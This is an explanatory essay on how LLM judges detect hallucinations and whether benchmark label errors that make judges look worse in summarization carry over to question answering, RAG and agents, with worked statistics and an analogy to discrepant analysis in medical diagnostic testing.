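# Whether LLM judges' detection of hallucinations carries over from summarization to question answering, retrieval-augmented generation and agents

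## What is an LLM judge of hallucinations, and what can be underestimated?

A hallucination is content in a language model's output that its source does not support, or that is false. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the input sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the article does not support, whether or not it is true, and later work extended it to factual errors. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace these changes and argue that, as a result, the term has different meanings in different parts of the field.

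Checking thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often prompt a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to decide whether the first one hallucinated. To learn how good a judge is, they score it on a benchmark, a set of outputs that human annotators have already labeled for hallucinations. The scoring treats these labels as correct, but they may not be. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed disputed labels in two summarization benchmarks and concluded that annotators had missed hallucinations. They suggested, but did not test, that other uses of language models might show the same effect.

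### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source material the model received, and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, whatever the source says. The two usually coincide, so they are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is factual but unfaithful, because it contradicts the passage.

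*HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a document says the 2024 Summer Games were held on Mars, and a model that has to answer from the document says Paris. That answer is true but unfaithful to the document. In the second, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host. By late 2024 that was false, but it matched what the model had learned. Bang and colleagues don't call the Tokyo answer a hallucination, because they define hallucination relative to the input and the training data, but anyone who checks answers against real-world facts would.

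For question answering, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formally defines two criteria, both of which compare the individual claims in an answer with a reference answer. The faithfulness criterion marks the answer as hallucinated if the reference fails to support even one claim. The factual criterion marks it only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and untrue. Suppose the question is who wrote *Dracula* and the reference is "Bram Stoker". Both criteria accept "Bram Stoker" and reject "Mary Shelley". Both also reject "Bram Stoker, in 1887", since the book appeared in 1897. They disagree on "Bram Stoker, in 1897", because the date is correct but absent from the reference. A judge with a faithfulness prompt therefore flags an answer that an annotator who checks facts would accept.

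A similar distinction separates claims that the source contradicts (intrinsic hallucinations) from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts (extrinsic hallucinations). Liu and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only when it is false by the chosen standard, and label unverifiable claims "unknown". Under Atasoy and colleagues' prompt, any claim the article does not support counts as a hallucination. Two careful people using these different definitions could therefore label the same summary differently without either making a mistake.

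### How a judge works

In its simplest form, an LLM judge receives a source and an output and returns a verdict. Atasoy and colleagues gave their judges an article, a summary and a one-line definition of hallucination. They asked for a reason and either the shortest exact stretch of the summary that was hallucinated (a span) or the word "none". The researchers then derived a yes-or-no verdict, which the prompt had not asked for, by counting every summary with a span as hallucinated.

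Other designs ask the judge directly for a verdict. The judge prompt in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) provides a question, some evidence and an answer, and asks for a label of 1 or 0 along with every hallucinated span. Some judges return a probability instead, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which an output counts as hallucinated. Others are given no source. A "blind" judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sees only the question and the answer, and is told to look for suspiciously specific details, contradictions of well-known facts and misplaced confidence.

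What a judge has to check the output against depends on the task.

**Summarization.** The model shortens a document, and the judge checks the summary only against that document. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company's revenue fell short of expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them.

In open-domain **question answering**, the model answers from memory. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, it might say Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. With no source document to compare the answer to, the judge checks whether it is true using a short reference answer, its own knowledge or a web search.

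In **retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)**, a search step fetches documents and the model answers from them. This resembles summarization, but the judge also needs a rule for documents that conflict with common knowledge, since an answer faithful to a wrong document is false. The judge may also have a lot to read. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a RAG benchmark whose source material averages about 9,300 characters and runs to 94,000.

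**Agents.** An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, usually by calling tools such as a browser or a database. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and updates its memory. A hallucination can enter at any of these points and carry into later steps. The judge reads the trajectory, which is the full record of steps, tool calls and tool results, and must compare each claim with the state of the environment at that moment. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They would call this a hallucination because the agent is wrong about what the page contains. If an agent reads the page correctly but chooses a bad action, it has made a planning error, which a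 judge of hallucinations should not flag.

### Three quantities that can come out too low

"Benchmarks underestimate hallucinations" could refer to the prevalence implied by the human labels, the accuracy credited to a judge, or the hallucination rate that a judge reports. Prevalence is the true share of items that contain a hallucination, and the labels give an estimate of it. The credited accuracy comes from comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. The reported rate is the share of outputs that the judge flags, so it needs no labels. Readers often see this reported rate presented as a model's "hallucination rate". For instance, *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, calculates it from a judge's verdicts on all of a model's responses.

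Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs contain a hallucination. The annotators flag 150 of these and none of the clean ones. The judge flags 160 of the 200 hallucinated outputs and 40 of the 800 clean ones, so it classifies 92% of the outputs correctly.

The labels give a prevalence of 15% when the true figure is 20%, and they make the judge look less accurate than it is. If the judge flags the 50 overlooked hallucinations as readily as the rest, it catches 40 of them, and all 40 are scored as false alarms. Its accuracy then appears to be 89%, and its precision (the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated) appears to be 60% when it is 80%. The annotators' errors don't affect the hallucination rate the judge reports, which stays at 20%. The judge's own misses would lower that rate. If it had found only 100 of the 200 hallucinations, with the same 40 false alarms, it would have reported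 14%.

Poor labels can make a judge look better or worse, depending on whether its errors resemble those of whoever wrote the labels. Suppose instead that the judge's 40 misses all fall among the 50 outputs that the annotators overlooked. Its true accuracy is still 92%, but its measured accuracy is now 95%, because the judge and the annotators missed many of the same hallucinations. Chen and colleagues found both effects when they replaced TRIVIA+'s careful human labels with worse ones. A judge whose prompt included a few labelled examples scored 73.8% against the careful labels. Its measured accuracy fell to 65.6% against labels with random errors and rose to 93.0% against labels written by another LLM judge.

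### The rate a judge reports

Write π for the prevalence, r for the judge's recall (the share of hallucinated items that it flags) and f for its false-alarm rate (the share of clean items that it flags). A fraction π of the items are hallucinated, and the judge flags r of those. The remaining 1 − π are clean, and it flags f of those. Adding the two gives

reported rate = πr + (1 − π)f.

Epidemiologists know this relation from imperfect screening tests, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, in terms of correct answers rather than hallucinated ones.

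Subtracting π from both sides leaves (1 − π)f − π(1 − r), which is the false alarms minus the misses. A judge therefore overstates the prevalence of hallucinations when its false alarms outnumber its misses, and understates it when they are fewer. The two are equal when the prevalence is f/(f + 1 − r).

There is a shortcut for anyone who knows a judge's precision. Precision is the correctly flagged share of all items, πr, divided by everything flagged, which is the reported rate. Rearranged, that gives

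reported rate / prevalence = recall / precision.

Take a judge with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the same one as in the example of 1,000 outputs:

| True prevalence | Reported rate | Precision | Recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% | 1.75 |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 0.85 |

The judge is the same in every row of the table. It reports nearly twice the true rate when hallucinations are rare, because it wrongly flags 5% of the many clean outputs, and it reports too few when they are common. Real data sets vary about this much even within one setting. Valjakka and colleagues tested the same three models on TriviaQA, a trivia data set, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They found hallucinations in 30.3% of the TriviaQA answers and 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers. The judge in the table would report about 28% for TriviaQA, which is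 nearly right, and about 59% for HotpotQA, which is 13 points too low.

Papers calculate a judge's recall and precision against benchmark labels, so the ratio of the two depends on how accurate those labels are. Chen and colleagues tested a judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on four sets of questions with source documents. Recall divided by precision was 1.11 on HaluEval, 1.78 on RAGTruth, 1.01 on Dolly and 1.37 on TRIVIA+. This means that on RAGTruth the judge flagged 78% more answers than the annotators did. The ratio can't show whether the judge raised many false alarms or the annotators missed many hallucinations. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a judge that reported exactly the right rate would have a ratio of 1.33 against the faulty labels.

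The formula can also be used to estimate prevalence from the reported rate. If r and f are known, prevalence equals (reported rate − f)/(r − f), so a reported 8.75% from the judge in the table converts back to 5%. The correction is only as good as the estimates of r and f. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge of transaction agents that had a recall of about 0.2 and reported no failures in one batch. The correction cannot scale up a rate of zero, and the paper concludes that such a rate cannot bound the true rate without human data. That seems right if the judge could be missing every failure of the kind in the batch. But if its recall were reliably 0.2 on every kind of failure, a long run of zeros would still be some evidence of a low rate.

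### What "transfer" could mean

In the strictest sense, detection carries over if a judge keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate when it moves from summarization to another setting. One round of human checking would then be enough for every setting, and the correction would work even where prevalence differs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes this assumption to apply a judge's error rates to comparisons between human reviewers, which the checked sample did not contain, and calls it "plausible but untested". Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. The judge they tested had recall ranging from 66% to 87% over the four data sets, and the published figures imply false-alarm rates between about 21% and 29%. Differences in label quality could account for part of that spread.

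A judge might instead meet the weaker requirement of ranking models correctly, so that the one with the higher reported rate really does hallucinate more. If r and f are the same for every model compared, and r is larger than f, the reported rate rises with prevalence, so the ranking is correct even if every reported rate is wrong. But r and f can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because that judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33 points.

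Ranking single answers is different from ranking models, and a judge that ranks answers well may still give unreliable scores. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out that a judge can keep answers in the right order after a change of task while its probabilities become unusable. They tested mostly small judges on new tasks and found that the mean squared error of these probabilities averaged 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time.

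Finally, transfer could mean that the bias keeps its direction, whatever its size. A judge's reported hallucination rate may not meet this condition even if its error rates stay the same. In the table, the reported rate goes from too high to too low when only prevalence changes. But when Atasoy and colleagues write that other settings may reveal "similar underestimation effects", they mean effects on the labels and the scores based on them. Their suggestion holds only if annotators in those settings also miss more hallucinations than they wrongly mark, and miss ones that the judges catch. If the new annotators were more careful, the suggestion could still fail, even with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate unchanged.

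## What did the summarization studies find?

The claim that benchmarks understate hallucinations is based on a review of 141 disputed summaries. Atasoy and colleagues had two inexpensive 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the news summaries in two datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed summaries on which the judges and the benchmark label did not all agree.

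### How the datasets got their labels

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries and QAGS-C contains 235. Both predate ChatGPT, so their summaries come from older systems. TRUE, a later collection of benchmarks, supplied a single yes-or-no label for each summary, which neither dataset originally had. Atasoy and colleagues used those labels unchanged.

For SummEval, three experts scored each summary's consistency with its article from 1 to 5. TRUE labels a summary hallucinated if any one of them scored it below 5. For QAGS-C, three annotators marked each sentence of a summary as consistent with the article or not. TRUE labels the summary hallucinated if at least two of them marked the same sentence inconsistent. By these labels, 18.4% of SummEval summaries and 51.9% of QAGS-C summaries are hallucinated.

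SummEval's rule is strict enough that one might expect its labels to overstate prevalence, if anything.

### The review

For each summary, the judges gave a reason and the span of any hallucination they found. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum.

At least one judge disagreed with the original label on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. An AI engineer and a research assistant, who both co-wrote the study, reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. Neither had worked on hallucination before. They saw the original label and both judges' reasons and spans, and they applied their own idea of what a hallucination is. They agreed on 36 of the 41 cases and 83 of the 100 when working separately, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they took a majority vote among the original label, the two judges and the two reviewers, so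 the judges' own verdicts could help decide the final label. Nobody reviewed the summaries on which the label and both judges agreed, and leaving these out can also bias the result.

The label counts here are calculated from the published percentages. In QAGS-C, the reviewers changed 16 labels from clean to hallucinated and 6 from hallucinated to clean, which raised prevalence from 51.9% to 56.17%. In SummEval, they changed 56 labels to hallucinated and 22 to clean, which raised prevalence from 18.4% to 20.5%. The SummEval increase reflects corrections to only the 100 cases they reviewed. If the other 142 follow the same pattern, prevalence would be about 23.5%.

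When both judges disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the judges in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 in SummEval (87%). The reviewers agreed with the judges more often when both flagged a summary that the label called clean (9 of 10 cases in QAGS-C and 34 of 34 in SummEval) than when both passed a summary that the label called hallucinated (6 of 11 in QAGS-C and 21 of 29 in SummEval). Across the two datasets, the judges were wrong about a third of the time when both passed a disputed summary.

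The judges also differed from each other. Gemini alone disagreed with the label in 35 cases, and the reviewers agreed with it in 26 of them. GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the label in 22 cases, and the reviewers agreed with it in 4. It had usually passed a summary that both Gemini and the original annotators considered hallucinated.

On QAGS-C, where the review covered every disagreement, the counts show what the new labels did to each judge's score:

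| Judge | Labels | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | original | 11 | 22 | 85.96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | revised | 1 | 22 | 90.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | original | 16 | 13 | 87.66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | revised | 1 | 8 | 96.17% |

After the review, almost all the apparent false alarms counted as correct detections, but the misses remained. GPT-5 Mini still had 22, because the reviewers removed six and added six others. The judges' reported rates were therefore also too low. GPT-5 Mini flagged 47% of the summaries and Gemini 53%, against a revised prevalence of 56%.

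For SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from 88.66% to about 91.00% for GPT-5 Mini and from 86.89% to about 90.69% for Gemini. These estimates can't be quite right, because in the same table the label and both judges agree on about 92.37% of summaries. Each judge is correct on all of those, so its accuracy must be at least that high. Applying the results of the 100 reviewed cases to all 242 gives roughly 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini. Under both sets of estimates, accuracy rises for both judges, and it rises more for Gemini.

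Atasoy and colleagues call the phenomenon "unlikely to be task specific" and suggest that a similar review might uncover it in question answering, RAG and agents, though they tested none of these. They reason that a RAG system, like a summarizer, writes from documents it has been given. But they also say they chose summarization because hallucinations are easier to detect there, since a checker can compare the text directly with its source. The judges' advantage over annotators may therefore shrink or disappear in harder settings.

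### How often the judges are wrong

Even within summarization, results depend heavily on which summaries the judge evaluates. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 750 summaries of 75 passages, with each passage summarized by the same ten language models. It used passages whose summaries caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the hallucinated spans.

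No detector scored above 62.3% in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries flagged and the share of clean summaries passed. Guessing would score 50%. Most errors were missed hallucinations. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of errors came from judging a summary consistent when it contained a clear and unwelcome hallucination.

These scores understate how well the same detectors would do on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed most of the easy ones. The detectors are also old, since the benchmark first appeared in October 2024. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) later reached 68.8% with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 84.0% when they also gave it the human annotations of the nine other summaries of the same passage. They left out summaries that the annotators considered borderline, so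 neither figure is directly comparable with the 62.3%.

Even with that help, o3-mini missed 74 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. Its labels imply a hallucination rate of 58%, compared with 66% from the annotators. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini also erred towards missing hallucinations on QAGS-C. The method also needs people to annotate other outputs from the same source first, which few users of a judge will have done.

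More recently, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini with its reasoning switched on. The judge had to mark the exact words that were hallucinated, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. On three sets of summaries, including FaithBench, it scored 0.495 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Part of the shortfall comes from where a span begins and ends, since a judge that marks a whole clause when the annotator marked one word loses points even though it found the error. But Huang and Lane also found that the judge missed subtle unsupported content and that some of the labels were wrong.

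Judges can err just as badly by marking errors that aren't there. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied hotel highlights, the short promotional blurbs that a language model writes from a hotel's description. Crowd workers checked 496 highlights, two per highlight, and the two sets of annotations contained 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556 errors in the same highlights, often for nonsensical reasons, while Google's Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. Asking the models to be more lenient, and showing them an example of a correct highlight, made them mark more errors.

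The human labels in this study were also poor. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, which included a text praising a Dubai hotel for its views across the Hudson River. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. In-house experts examined 60 of the workers' annotations and found no real error in 32. If that share is typical, the workers marked roughly 150 real errors. Ignoring any errors the workers missed, Gemma 3's count would then be close to the real number, and GPT-4o's would be more than three times too high.

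Here the annotators marked too much, the reverse of what Atasoy and colleagues found. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect this happened because the descriptions were long, and workers who could not quickly find a detail in the text marked it as an error. Annotators of RAG and agent outputs often have far more to read than a hotel description, so they could also mark too much.

An Airbnb study, *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compared a judge with human annotators more directly. An expert auditor labeled model-written notes on 522 support cases. The study then scored both a GPT-4o judge and the majority vote of ordinary annotators over three passes against the auditor's labels.

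The judge had 73% recall and 41% precision in detecting notes that were untrue to the conversation, compared with 46% and 33% for the annotators. The judge also did better on nearly every other measure, although the annotators had slightly higher recall on whether a note covered the customer's problem. Accuracy on truthfulness was almost the same, at 93.5% for the judge and 92.9% for the annotators. But accuracy is not very informative here, because the published figures imply that only about one note in twenty was untruthful, so passing every note would have scored about 95%.

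The result supports half of Atasoy and colleagues' argument. Annotators missed more than half of the untruthful notes, so scoring a judge against their labels would have counted many of its correct detections as false alarms and understated its accuracy. But dividing the annotators' recall by their precision shows that they flagged about 1.4 times as many notes as were untruthful, so their labels would also have overstated prevalence. The judge was the better checker, but it would have reported about 1.8 times the true rate.

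### Whole-summary labels can hide a bad sentence

Some of the disagreement between annotators and judges may come from how annotators read summaries. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, however good the rest is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary don't apply this rule and tend to accept a summary when most of it is right.

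To test this, the researchers had five open-weight models judge each sentence separately, scoring it 1 if faithful and 0 if unfaithful. They then combined the sentence scores in two ways to see which correlated more closely with the human labels. Taking the minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 gives the whole summary a 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0.67.

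Suppose a summary has M sentences, each faithful with probability p independently of the others, and the judge makes no mistakes. If annotators follow the strict rule, their label is identical to the minimum, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. The correlation ρ between their label and the mean is lower:

ρ² = Mp^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)).

With three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95. So a label that correlates better with the mean than with the minimum suggests that annotators were not following the rule.

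Judges' mistakes hurt the minimum more than the mean, since one wrongly flagged sentence makes a faithful summary look unfaithful. The mean could therefore come out ahead even if the annotators were perfectly strict. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors the judges could make before the test stopped working, and labeled 492 sentences by hand to measure how many they made. All five judges stayed within the limits. The worst was wrong on 28.6% of the sentences in one dataset, where the limit was 32.2%.

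The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other. With the largest judge on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean correlated better for three of the five judges.

The researchers also looked for summaries that had a "faithful" label but contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged, and checked a sample of those sentences by hand:

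| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two benchmarks with the clearest effect are also the messiest. AggreFact-Other includes isolated claims and answers to questions, and the hand-labeling set aside 54% of its sampled sentences as fragments or unclear. In HaluEval, many of the confirmed errors were bits of website text that had leaked into the summaries, so they are weak evidence of how carefully people read. The share was only 2% on AggreFact-CNN, which consists of news summaries and is the closest of the four benchmarks to the datasets that Atasoy and colleagues used. The true share could be higher, since this count leaves out any error that at least one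 of the five judges missed. A simulation also showed that the correlation test can barely detect the bias on AggreFact-CNN, because the mean would lead by only 0.03 with 60% of the labels following the lenient rule.

Averaging across sentences can't explain the errors in QAGS-C, because its annotators labeled each sentence separately. If averaging were the main cause of missed hallucinations, SummEval should have had more of them, since its experts scored whole summaries. But the reviewers overturned 14% of QAGS-C's clean labels (16 of 113), compared with about 10% for SummEval when the reviewed cases are extrapolated to all 242. This comparison doesn't rule out the bias, because TRUE required three perfect scores, which may have reduced the number of missed hallucinations in SummEval. Annotators could also average across the claims within a sentence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test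 on two datasets with sentence-level labels, splitting each sentence into smaller claims, and the mean again correlated better for every judge. A manual check also found unsupported claims in sentences that people had marked as faithful.

### Ambiguous summaries and true additions

An annotator and a judge sometimes disagree without either making a mistake, because the summary is ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel says that Europe can no longer fully depend on others "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". One reader takes this to mean that she was reacting to Brexit and to Trump's comments on climate change, which the article supports. Another takes it to mean that Trump had commented on both, which the article does not support.

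Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has several correct readings, given the article, and these lead to opposite verdicts. They list 16 types of ambiguity, some of which involve inference. For example, an article that says a boy's parents rescued him from a pit may or may not support a summary that says they "jumped in". They propose identifying ambiguous summaries first and scoring judges only on the rest. Atasoy and colleagues had no category for ambiguous summaries, so each one in their review had to be labeled either clean or hallucinated.

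A summary can also contain background that is true but absent from the article. FaithBench labels such additions "benign", and labels cases on which people may reasonably differ "questionable". On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among its specialists was 0.749 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content, but fell to 0.582 when they also had to identify the questionable cases.

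Whether benign additions count as hallucinations can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues found unwanted hallucinations in 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, tying it with Llama-3.1-70B for third place among the ten models. When questionable and benign content also counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose to 82.67% and it fell to seventh, while Llama-3.1-70B stayed third at 68%.

Human writers also add background information. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models on five datasets. The human summaries were more accurate than the models' when checked against outside knowledge. When checked only against the source, they scored below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews, which presents scientific papers to general readers. The SciNews prompt invites explanations of technical terms,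 and these explanations often include true statements that are not in the paper. The prompts for the other four datasets forbid outside information, and there the human summaries did not score below the models' average on either check. The choice of standard therefore matters more when the task gives writers a reason to add information.

The prompt that Atasoy and colleagues used makes no exception for true additions. If an annotator let a harmless addition pass and labeled the summary clean, both judges could have flagged it, and a reviewer who had just read their reasons might well have agreed with them. The label would then have changed because the standard was stricter, not because the annotator had missed anything. Atasoy and colleagues accept that differing ideas of hallucination explain part of the disagreement, and they report no pattern in the cases where the reviewers favored the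 judges. It is therefore unknown how many of the 72 changes from clean to hallucinated corrected real oversights.

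## Can the way disagreements are reviewed produce the result by itself?

The way disagreements are reviewed can produce part of the result by itself. After the review, both judges' scores and the prevalence were higher. The reviewers looked only at disputed summaries, so none of their decisions could have lowered the judges' combined score. The rise in prevalence is more informative, because prevalence could have fallen.

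### Why the combined score could not fall

Each summary has a label and two judges' verdicts, and each of the three is either "hallucinated" or "clean". If all three match, nobody reviews the summary. Otherwise, either both judges disagree with the label, or the judges disagree with each other and the label matches one of them. The reviewers then keep the label or change it, which leaves five cases:

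| Before the review | Reviewers' decision | Judges that match the label | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and both judges agree | none | 2 → 2 | yes → yes |
| Both judges disagree with the label | keep it | 0 → 0 | no → no |
| Both judges disagree with the label | change it | 0 → 2 | no → yes |
| Judges disagree with each other | keep it | 1 → 1 | no → no |
| Judges disagree with each other | change it | 1 → 1 | no → no |

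No row contains a fall, so neither three-way agreement nor the sum of the two judges' accuracies can go down. Both rise only when the reviewers side with both judges against the label. Each such decision adds one summary to the three-way agreement and one correct verdict to each judge's total, so the sum of the accuracies must rise by exactly twice as much as the agreement. On QAGS-C, the accuracies rose by 4.25 and 8.51 points, which together are twice the 6.38-point rise in agreement. The published estimates for SummEval (2.34, 3.80 and 7.62) break this rule, which is another sign that they contain an error.

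One judge's score can still fall, because when the judges disagree with each other, changing the label takes a correct verdict from one and gives it to the other. On QAGS-C, each judge gained 15 correct verdicts from summaries where both had disagreed with the original label. Where the judges disagreed with each other, label changes moved a net five correct verdicts from GPT-5 Mini to Gemini, so Gemini gained 20 in all and GPT-5 Mini gained 10.

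Settling the disagreements by coin toss would also have raised the judges' scores. Both judges disagreed with the label on 21 QAGS-C summaries. Coin tosses would have changed about half of those labels and raised the judges' average accuracy by about 4.5 points, compared with 6.4 points from the real review. The evidence that the labels were wrong is therefore how often the reviewers sided with the two judges, not the higher scores. Reviewers sided with them in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C, which coin tosses would match or exceed about 4% of the time, and in 55 of 63 on SummEval, which coin tosses would almost never reach. This is strong evidence only if the reviewers made their decisions independently of the judges.

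### Why prevalence could have fallen

Prevalence rises when reviewers change a clean label and falls when they change a hallucinated one. Of the 41 disputed QAGS-C summaries, 17 were labeled clean and 24 hallucinated, so deciding each label by coin toss would have lowered prevalence by about 1.5 points. The reviewers changed 16 of the 17 clean labels but only 6 of the 24 hallucinated ones. The rise on QAGS-C therefore came from the reviewers' judgment, not from the choice of summaries.

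SummEval is less clear-cut. Of the 100 labels the reviewers examined, 61 were clean, largely because Gemini had flagged many summaries that the annotators had passed. Deciding the disputes by coin toss would have raised prevalence by about 0.7 points, a third of the actual 2.1-point rise. I expect this effect to be stronger where hallucinations are rare. Most outputs are then clean, so a judge's false alarms can make up most of the disputes, and each one that a reviewer wrongly accepts adds to prevalence.

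Prevalence would also rise if the reviewers leaned towards finding hallucinations. They labeled 83% of the disputed summaries in QAGS-C and 73% in SummEval "hallucinated", and Atasoy and colleagues describe a general tendency to favor that label at any sign of inconsistency.

### Errors that nobody disputed

Both judges matched the annotators' label on 194 summaries in QAGS-C and 1,358 in SummEval. The revised scores count all of these as correct, although the annotators and both judges may have missed the same hallucination or flagged the same clean summary. The review could not find such errors, and any wrong label it did find was one that at least one judge had got right.

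Every shared error is an uncounted mistake by both judges, so leaving these errors out can only raise the judges' measured accuracy. Shared misses lower the prevalence estimate, while shared false alarms raise it. If 10 of the 96 QAGS-C summaries that everyone passed contained a hallucination, prevalence would be about 60% instead of 56%, and Gemini's accuracy would be 92% instead of 96%. The original labels would then understate prevalence by more than Atasoy and colleagues found, but the judges would be less accurate than their revised scores imply.

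### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers had this problem with tests for chlamydia. The usual reference was cell culture, which almost never gives a false positive but does miss infections. When more sensitive tests appeared, many of their apparent false positives were infections that culture had missed. So researchers retested only the specimens on which culture and the new test disagreed, then recalculated the new test's accuracy. They call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) dates the practice to at least 1984 and the first published concerns about it to a 1996 paper by Hadgu.

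They illustrate the problem with a study that evaluated an antigen test on 324 patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan. Culture found 23 infections, and the antigen test detected 20 of them, a recall of 87.0%. The two tests disagreed on ten specimens, which the researchers retested with PCR, a method that detects DNA. PCR confirmed four of the seven infections that only the antigen test had found and two of the three that only culture had found. By this count, the antigen test had detected 24 of 26 infections, a recall of 92.3%.

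But PCR results were also available for the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests, and two of those were positive. Including them gives 24 of 28, or 85.7%, which is lower than the original figure. Two specimens removed the whole improvement because there were so few infections. Alonzo and Pepe count a patient as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, which lowers the figure further, to 82.8%.

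The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted this criticism. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to calculate accuracy from results revised in this way, and points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Manufacturers may still report the retest results alongside the original figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports its investigation of the discrepancies this way, without using the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

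A sound alternative, which statisticians call partial verification, is to check a random sample of the agreed cases too, then scale up the results. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) sort the cases into four groups by the two tests' results and check a sample from each. They multiply each group's share of all cases by the infected share of its sample, then add the four products to estimate the prevalence. In their invented example, 800 checks give about as precise an estimate of the new test's recall as 1,450 would without the grouping.

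One reasonable defense of discrepant analysis is that the original figures are biased too. Hawkins and colleagues note that the revised figures are always higher but not always further from the truth. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* compares the two biases for chlamydia tests that amplify DNA. It concludes that discrepant analysis generally gives a better estimate of how often the new test is right about uninfected people, but that its estimate of recall depends heavily on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

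The earlier example of 1,000 outputs behaves in much the same way. The annotators missed 50 of the 200 hallucinations, and the judge caught 40 of those 50. Suppose that reviewers who never make a mistake settle every dispute:

| | Original labels | After the review | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| Judge's accuracy | 89% | 93% | 92% |
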